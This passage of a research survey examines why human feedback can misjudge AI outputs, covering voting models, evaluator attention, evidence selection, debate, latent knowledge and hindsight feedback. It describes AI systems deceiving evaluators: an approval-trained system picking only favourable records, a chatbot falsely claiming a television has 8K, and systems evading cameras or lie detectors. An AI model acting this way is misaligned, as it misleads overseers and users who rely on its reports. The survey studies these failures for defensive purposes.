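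| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention | Observed log odds | Votes for the better program | Log odds after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.07 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |

Every majority is right, but a Bradley–Terry model has to summarise the votes with one score per program. When votes are close to even, the best scores are approximately those whose differences come closest to the observed log odds, by least squares. If evaluators compare each pair equally often and the scores sum to zero, each score is the program's total log odds against the other two, divided by three:

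$$r_A = \frac{0.1 + 0.1}{3} \approx 0.07, \qquad r_B = \frac{-0.1 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.13, \qquad r_C = \frac{-0.1 - 0.5}{3} = -0.20$$

The model ranks B first. B gets a lot of credit for beating C only because evaluators could easily see the difference between them. A system trained on these scores would learn to write programs like B, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't change that. Xing finds the same order without the approximation when all the log odds are four times as large.

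The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer chooses to compare. With the same log odds, A would rank first if more than half of the comparisons were between A and B and the rest were split equally between the other two pairs.

### The cycle test

A developer can check whether any set of scores would reproduce the votes. Going round a loop of comparisons, the differences between scores cancel:

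$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

Scores can therefore match the observed log odds only if those log odds also sum to zero around the loop. In the example they sum to $0.1 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so no scores can match them. Xing proves that matching scores exist exactly when the log odds around every loop sum to zero.

Votes can fail this test even when the majorities don't form a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that circular preferences arise when the part of the votes that scores can't reproduce outweighs the part they can.

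Passing the test doesn't show that evaluators inspected the outputs well. If they all favour tidy programs by the same amount, every loop can still sum to zero, and the fitted scores will include a bonus for tidiness. A fault that nobody can see won't make the test fail either, because evaluators vote as if it didn't exist.

### Why more votes don't settle it

The even split between the two customer programs has many possible explanations. Each row below gives log odds of zero.

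| Default towards the first program | Attention | Informed difference in value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The programs are equally good |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | The first is much better, and nobody noticed |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | The first is much better, but the second looks nicer |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −3 | The second is much better, but the first looks nicer |

Xing proves that this problem is general. For any values and any levels of attention, a learner can find defaults that reproduce the votes exactly. Ruling out defaults helps only partly, because the learner can still recover only the product of attention and value from the votes, not either one separately. A larger reward model would not remove this ambiguity. The correction based on belief matrices avoids some of this difficulty only because the learner gets the evaluator's beliefs from elsewhere.

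When attention is low, a learner needs many more evaluators to tell which program is better, even if it knows how low attention is. Suppose one program is better by 1 and there is no default. At an attention of 1, the better program gets 73% of the votes, and the majority vote of 11 evaluators is right about 95% of the time. At an attention of 0.1, the better program gets 52.5%, and the same reliability takes about 1,080 evaluators. Random error in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a lean about a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many votes.

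Xing gives a minimum for any method. To tell whether an output is better or worse by $\delta$, with at most a probability $\alpha$ of error, a learner needs

$$n \geq \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

votes. With no attention, no number is enough. A developer in the example could therefore pay nearly a hundred times as much for a careful verdict as for a glance and still come out ahead.

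### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the cycle test to public votes from Chatbot Arena. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, the data covered 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing measured the cyclic share, the part of the squared log odds (weighted by votes) that no set of scores can reproduce. Chance alone produces some cyclic share, so Xing estimated how much by fitting ordinary scores and using them to simulate the votes 2,000 times.

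The cyclic share was 4.2% in the real votes and 2.5% on average in the simulations. A share of 4.2% or more would arise by chance less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.008$), so a single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes. The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$).

The misfit is also small. Ordinary scores lose about 0.0034 bits per comparison, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The cyclic share is 31% in the three-program example, so the Arena result gives little reason to think such reversals are common on the leaderboard. Xing also points out that the votes combine many people and many questions, and that the platform chose which models to compare. The result is consistent with uneven attention but doesn't establish it.

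### Other reasons for votes that don't fit

People with different tastes can produce a cycle of majority preferences even if they have all inspected everything. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters, who rank three options a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), such a cycle becomes almost certain under mild assumptions as the number of possible responses grows.

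Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) offer similarity as another explanation in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Using 1.8 million Arena votes, they found that people favor the stronger of two related models more often than ordinary scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For versions of the same model, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which would turn a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, but can't rule out that differences between voters explain the result.

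They present this as evidence against the attention account, which they think predicts less decisive votes when outputs are hard to tell apart. But under Xing's formula, similar outputs don't have to get less attention. In the three-program example, B and C are near-copies, and they get the most attention because their one difference is easy to spot. The disagreement is about what sets the multiplier, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

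Bakshi and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using outside information. They coded the types of relationship between models before looking at any votes, then estimated one multiplier for each type rather than for each pair. A developer could similarly estimate one multiplier for evaluators who ran the code and another for those who only read it. This would show how much more decisive the first group was, but a shared default could still mislead both groups. In the Arena data, a correction of this kind barely changed the leaderboard order.

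An explicit tie is ambiguous too. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties in Arena-style votes had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. Ties were 37% more likely on questions rated very easy, where both models probably answered well. On such questions, a voter may be right to call the two answers equal even if one model is more capable.

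Some evaluators may also have no opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer questions about values without holding a settled view. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the study's data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### What response times and gaze can show

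To look for evidence outside the votes, Xing reanalysed an experiment reported in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017). Twenty-five people chose which of two lines was closer to a target angle, with no time limit, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers set the angles, so the true difference was known in each of the 31,854 trials that Xing used.

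Some people were six times as sensitive to the same difference as others. This is consistent with uneven attention, though differences in eyesight or effort could also produce it. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which line was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

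Looking at a line for one extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real difference. People may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose. But when Tavares and colleagues manipulated how long 20 people looked at each line in a second experiment, their choices shifted, so looking can also influence the decision, more by favoring the line being looked at than by helping people inspect it carefully.

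Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain how times could help a learner. In their model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the evaluator then chooses. If $b$ is the threshold and $v$ is the difference in value, the probability of choosing the better output is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}$$

From choices alone, a learner can therefore estimate only the product of a person's caution and the difference in value they see. Someone who demands twice as much evidence but sees half the difference makes the same choices and takes four times as long on average. With response times, the method can recover the average preference of people with different tastes, even if each person votes only once.

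The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues list as a limitation. This is a serious problem for measuring inspection, because an evaluator who skims has a low threshold. A vote after five seconds could mean that the difference was obvious or that the evaluator barely looked. A learner also can't use response times to detect a fault that was missing from the evidence on the screen, because the fault affected neither the choice nor the time taken.

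Response times have so far been less useful for judgements of text. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, using agreement between annotators as a stand-in for preference strength. Agreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with response time, while an annotator's response times typically had a correlation of 0.47 with text length. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which probably obscured any link between response time and preference strength, so a simpler task might give better results.

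A developer can learn more about inspection from a record of what people read than from their total reading time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of AI responses and had 300 people reveal it by moving a mouse over it. Participants often skipped the ends of responses, and they reread something in 54% of trials. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, while long reading times were associated with lower agreement.

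Such a record could show that an evaluator never uncovered the line containing the date error, but not whether an evaluator who uncovered the line understood it. De Langis and colleagues note that low coverage is also ambiguous, since a reader may stop early out of carelessness or because one response is clearly worse.

Developers can test an even split more directly by changing how people inspect the outputs. If people who only read the two customer programs split 50–50, developers could ask a similar group to run both on the shop's spreadsheet. A 90–10 result would show that the first group had missed something. Another even split would make it more likely that the choice is a close call, provided that the spreadsheet included customers with records from different months.

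## Can an AI system choose what the evaluator sees?

To expose the date fault, somebody has to find customers with records from different months. The shop owner could leave that search to an AI system and look only at the records it picks. This would save her time, but the system might leave out the records that would expose the fault.

Suppose the program gives wrong results for 10% of customers, and the owner has time to look up three. If she picks them at random, she has a 27% chance of seeing a wrong result. An assistant that searches for conflicting dates could show her three wrong results. A system rewarded for her approval could instead learn to show her three correct ones. Every record she saw would be genuine, and she would have less reason to suspect a fault than before she looked.

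So it matters whether the system that picks the records gains from her approval. The system that wrote the program does, but an assistant that only helps her judge does not. Even with no incentive to hide anything, the system that wrote the program may overlook the same fault when picking records that it overlooked when writing the program. A separate assistant built on the same model may overlook it too.

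### Quotes without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how much of an AI assistant's work evaluators should see. The study used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by trained fact-checkers. The assistant, a fine-tuned Gemini model, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid runs agreed.

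The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of online workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the combined accuracy.

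They then tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different selection from the assistant's output. Each group had about 72 people. The table gives individual workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What workers saw | All sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
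|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(A chart caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the other results. The 45% is implied by the rest of its row.)

The quotes helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but led workers to rely on it too much when it was wrong. Also showing the AI's confidence didn't prevent this. The quotes could be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, because workers could draw their own.

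The advantage of quotes over no assistance was statistically significant ($p = 0.023$), but the researchers tested nine kinds of assistance. Even if none of them worked, at least one would show a difference this large up to about a fifth of the time. Workers who saw search results without selected quotes scored 68.7%, so selecting quotes may have helped, but the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

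Every kind of assistance in this study, including selected evidence, slowed workers down, and search results alone slowed them most. Over-reliance persisted even when the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided workers on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

The benefit of quotes disappeared once workers had practised. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, slightly higher than the earlier group had scored with quotes. In that round, quotes made no significant difference, and showing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practice also makes the study's best overall result, 91.3%, harder to interpret. That result came from combining the AI's verdicts with votes by workers who saw quotes, some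 of whom had taken part before, while the 89.3% comparison figure came from the first round. When the researchers later tested practised workers, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without.

### Reopening the pages an agent used

An assistant can also select evidence from a record of another system's work. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool for checking answers from agents that browse the web. In 96 records of such agents at work, the agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, but only 2.2 held evidence for the answer. The tool uses a language model to pick out these pages, reopens them as live web pages with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts.

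In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park instead. A user of HANSEL can see the wrong location highlighted on the page, change it and get the right list. With an ordinary link, the site might open without the agent's settings, and the user would have to recreate the search.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary interface with source links for the other four. They could consult the agent's full log in both cases.

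| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when people reached the correct answer | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were faster and reported less effort with HANSEL, but the study was too small to show whether they were more accurate. Their confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Confidence also rose among people who missed errors when using the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, and warn that people may trust the selected evidence too much.

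HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, but they marked only pages needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. HANSEL also instructs the language model to leave out plans that the agent abandoned. If the agent had seen a cheaper apartment during an abandoned search, the page that refuted its answer might not appear. Pages the agent never visited can't appear, although users can look further from the live pages. In one task, an agent answered from memory, but a user who saw no evidence pages would still know to check elsewhere.

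### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide things

An assistant can have a good reason to leave things out, even when it shares the evaluator's goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant earn the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Each may see things the other can't.

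In one example, a person wants to install CUDA from a list of versions, only some of which work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones work but can't send a message. It can only remove versions from the list, so its best choice is to remove the incompatible ones. If two of five listed versions work, a person choosing at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

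Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have done something else that had the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but gave the person strictly more information. To compare two observations, write $P(o \mid s)$ for the probability that the person sees $o$ when the true state is $s$. The observation described by $\hat{P}$ is at most as informative if some rule $F$ can produce it from the first without knowing the state:

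$$\hat{P}(o' \mid s) = \sum_o F(o' \mid o)\,P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Deleting entries from the full list produces the shortened one, and nobody can recover those entries from the shortened list alone. Removing versions therefore counts as interference.

This changes if the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions. She can then infer from the shortened list which versions work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, taking into account what the person can infer from knowing it. They prove that the person and assistant can always achieve the best possible result without interference in this second sense. Knowing the policy also keeps her beliefs calibrated, though interference may leave her more uncertain.

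The assistant has no need even to take individual interfering actions in two cases, provided that the person makes the best use of what she sees:

- The assistant has no private information, meaning that the person can work out everything it observes from her own observations.
- The assistant can send the person unlimited messages at no cost, and she understands them. In the CUDA example, it could leave the list alone and name the compatible versions.

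Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to learn what she wants. Suppose it must later choose between a machine built for graphics chips and one built for ordinary processors, and doesn't know which she prefers. Today she can choose only between two ordinary machines. By making one of them look like a graphics machine, the assistant could learn her preference from her choice. It no longer has this reason to interfere if she can tell it what she prefers.

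Human error provides another reason, which better communication doesn't remove. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. If the person chooses by the same logistic formula that reward models use, with $\beta = 1$, the average results are

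$$\text{manual: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \frac{7}{1+e^{-7}}\right) \approx 3.86, \qquad \text{summary: } \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93$$

The summary does better because the formula treats people as careless about small differences, and the summary hides which differences are small. The formula leaves out the time it takes to read a manual and the risk of misreading it, so it covers only part of the usual argument for summaries.

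The model also has a counterpart to the hidden error messages that Lang and colleagues studied. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, for an average of 0.5. The assistant's reward depends on the result of her decision and it gains nothing by looking successful, so the best assistant turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

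An evaluator who sees a short list can't tell from the list alone whether the assistant removed clutter or evidence of a mistake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they hide something and let users override it.

### Letting a rival choose evidence too

Developers can also give a second AI system the same evidence and reward it for exposing what the first one left out. If one system shows the shop owner three correct customer records, its rival can show her a wrong one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this training method in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems take turns making short statements, a judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

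In one debate experiment, both debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter their values.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest side wins, liar commits to a digit first |
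|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column isn't fully comparable with the first. Once both sides had committed, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, although the researchers also counted a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies would have succeeded. In the middle column, the judge chose among all ten digits and was 11.5 to 15 points more accurate with competition than with random pixels.

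Committing to a claim stops a liar from switching stories when a pixel counts against the first one. It also keeps debates short. Suppose one system claims that 4,096 invoices add up to a certain total. It gives a total for each half, and its rival says which half is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 12 rounds they disagree about a single invoice. The judge only has to check some additions and read that invoice. Irving and colleagues use a similar procedure for counting prime numbers. They show that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle far harder questions than the judge could by checking a single system's answer.

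The invoice has to be genuine, since the judge can't settle a dispute about evidence that neither side can prove. The rules must also let debaters show the right kind of evidence. In the digit experiment, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and a 5 passed easily for an 8. Debaters could reveal only pixels that formed part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

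Researchers have since tested debate on written texts that the debaters can quote but the judge can't read. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), judges in such experiments can do better with a debate than with a single adviser because the debaters bring them evidence from the text. The advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes people made when judging a single adviser's case arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. Those experiments assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so they show what a biased adviser can do by choosing the evidence, but not how often a real system would do it.

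In more recent work, debate gave a modest benefit to judges who had no text to consult. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters argued from their own knowledge rather than quoting a hidden document. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The starting figures were low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

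AI judges benefited less consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues found that using a stronger AI judge barely made up for a missing source.

Even when nothing is hidden from the judge, a rival model can help by pointing out where to look. Elasky and colleagues had one model write a program or solve a logic puzzle, another criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument added little to the benefit of a single critique.

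In the study by Jain and colleagues, one group of workers saw an argument that each sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They scored 64.9%, no better than unaided workers, though they didn't over-rely on the AI. This was a weak test of debate because the workers could search the web themselves, the assistant had no training in arguing both sides, and the workers had twice as much text to read as those in the next longest condition.

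### Asking about what nobody can check

Debate needs some piece of evidence that the judge can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what to do when no such evidence reaches the evaluator. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture.

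To predict that false picture, the system must somehow represent that the plan interferes with the camera. The problem is getting the system to report this *latent knowledge*, meaning information inside the model that its ordinary output doesn't reveal. Extra cameras might help, but a sufficiently capable system could find plans that interfere with those too.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part that answers questions, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts what the system represents into terms people understand. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

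| What happens to the diamond | What people would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly takes it | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

People can reliably label only the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers, so the labels provide no basis for preferring the direct translator. More examples of the same kind don't help. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

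Training might still favour the direct translator, because the system already represents what happened, and translating that could be simpler than simulating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but want a method that works even in the worst case. They show that training on easy questions could fail, not that it usually will.

Researchers have made some progress by examining models' internal activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an AI auditor tried to discover a secret that researchers had trained another model to keep. The auditor was more successful when it had information from interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a model, than when it saw only a prompt and the model's response. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use activations to distinguish a model that is hiding an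 answer from one that doesn't know it.

In the secret-keeping experiment, researchers planted the secret, so they could check whether the auditor found it. With the vault, people would have to trust such a tool in cases where they can't check its answer. The method in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* also works only on models that nobody has trained to evade it. If developers rewarded a system for passing the test, training could teach it to hide knowledge in ways the test misses.

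## How can training combine feedback given with different access?

A developer could receive feedback on the shop's customer program from dozens of reviewers who read the code, a few who ran it, and the owner, who complains two weeks later that catalogues are coming back from customers' old addresses. Ordinary RLHF puts all this feedback into one dataset and gives a reviewer's glance at the code the same weight as the owner's complaint, although she has seen what the program did to her records.

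### Feedback after the outcome

Evaluators who give feedback immediately have to predict how an output will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such feedback rewards a system for making people too optimistic. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge. Lang and colleagues had studied a different limit, evaluators' inability to see what a system did.

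Write $z$ for a user's state of mind after talking to the system, and $EU(s,z)$ for the value they can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. Immediate feedback reflects the foresight value, and feedback after a simulated outcome reflects the hindsight value:

$$V_{\text{fore}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hind}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

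Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world, and $P^W$ comes from a world model, an AI model that predicts outcomes. The conversation affects the foresight value through both the user's actions and the outcomes they expect, but it affects the hindsight value only through their actions.

In one example, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions on offer have 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third costs $1,010, and the shop's data don't give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the third one had 8K, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

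The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If the world model's prompt included the conversation, the model might treat the false claim as fact and simulate a customer enjoying an 8K picture, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues therefore propose leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

They point out that the system then has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, even if those predictions are inaccurate. The inaccuracies can still do harm, because the system can learn which purchases the world model overrates, even though it can't cause these errors. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that every cheap television has 8K, training will favour recommending cheap televisions.

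The outcome also has to extend far enough into the future. If later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and rewards lie between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference between two returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The shop owner would learn nothing from a simulation that ended before her next mailing.

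### Testing hindsight on shoppers

In the main experiments, a chatbot had a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. The customer needed one particular feature. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. The results in the table are for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B.

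| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A developer who measured only satisfaction would have chosen the chatbot that did customers the most harm. Encouragingly, using the weaker world model reduced the benefit only slightly, but a purchase is easy to simulate when a product table shows whether it was suitable.

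Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who used prepared answers to choose a product. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
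| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so immediate feedback from these people would hardly have distinguished the two chatbots. The outcome separated them clearly.

These participants judged the finished chatbots, but the training feedback came from simulated customers. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios, and the simulated preference matched the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish much, since a simulator that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match all 10 about once in 18 attempts. The chatbots were also small and are now several generations old, and real advice rarely depends on a single required feature.

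Evaluators with hindsight can still miss mistakes. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. During its training, evaluators saw whether the chosen product was suitable, but not what the alternatives offered. An evaluator would have seen that the customer was satisfied, but not that the customer could have spent $180 less. Liang and colleagues also tested a version of hindsight that reveals everything about all the options, but developers will seldom have that information outside a simulation.

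### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

Real outcomes arrive late and simulated ones can be wrong, so developers still have to pay for ordinary verdicts. With a fixed budget, they can pay many people to read programs or a few to run them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. A small model supplied labels with some errors at an assumed price of 10 cents each, while correct labels cost $1 each. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheaper labels and then on the correct ones.

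The table shows the best mixture they found at each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last column follows from the prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap share of labels | Cheap share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

When the budget is small, cheap labels are the better purchase because they improve the model somewhat, while the same money buys too few correct labels to teach it much. After the model has trained on enough cheap labels, another adds little, and the remaining money is better spent on correct ones. When the budget is large, developers can buy enough correct labels that they don't need cheap ones.

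Larger models needed fewer labels. On a set of exam questions, training on 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's ability to answer, but it brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Developers may therefore need few careful labels for today's models, at least when the model can already answer correctly and training only has to teach it which question people are asking.

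The cheap labels in this experiment may have been more useful than labels based on a glance at the customer program, because the small model that produced them had first trained on 8,000 correct labels, a cost the budgets leave out. If readers all missed the date fault, they would consistently train the larger model to prefer programs that have it. The careful labels would then have to correct that preference as well as add detail.

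Mallen and Belrose also tried using the careful labels on the items the model was least sure about after its first round of training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, a gain about as large as the variation between runs, and made no difference at the other budgets. This method also delays training, because people can't start the careful labelling until the first round ends. And it can miss the items that most need inspection, because the model would be confident about programs with the date fault if every reader had approved them.

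### Which items, and which parts of them

Developers who pick items for careful inspection can also record how likely each one was to be picked. Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, combine AI labels for every item with expert labels for a chosen few. They work with sequences of decisions, but a single-step version shows the idea. Write $\hat{r}_i$ for the cheap label on item $i$, $r_i$ for the expert's, and $\lambda_i$ for the probability that the expert gets the item. $C_i$ is 1 if the expert does get it and 0 otherwise. The estimated average is

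$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{r}_i + \frac{C_i}{\lambda_i}\,(r_i - \hat{r}_i)\right]$$

Each correction stands in for similar items the expert never saw. If an item had a one in ten chance of reaching the expert, its correction counts ten times. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the original labels are, as long as every item has some chance of reaching the expert and the developer knows that chance.

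The uncertainty is smallest when $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the root mean square error of the non-expert label. Suppose non-expert verdicts are wrong on 4% of short programs and 36% of long ones. The root mean square errors are then 0.2 and 0.6, so a long program should be three times as likely to reach the expert, even though the error rate on long programs is nine times as high.

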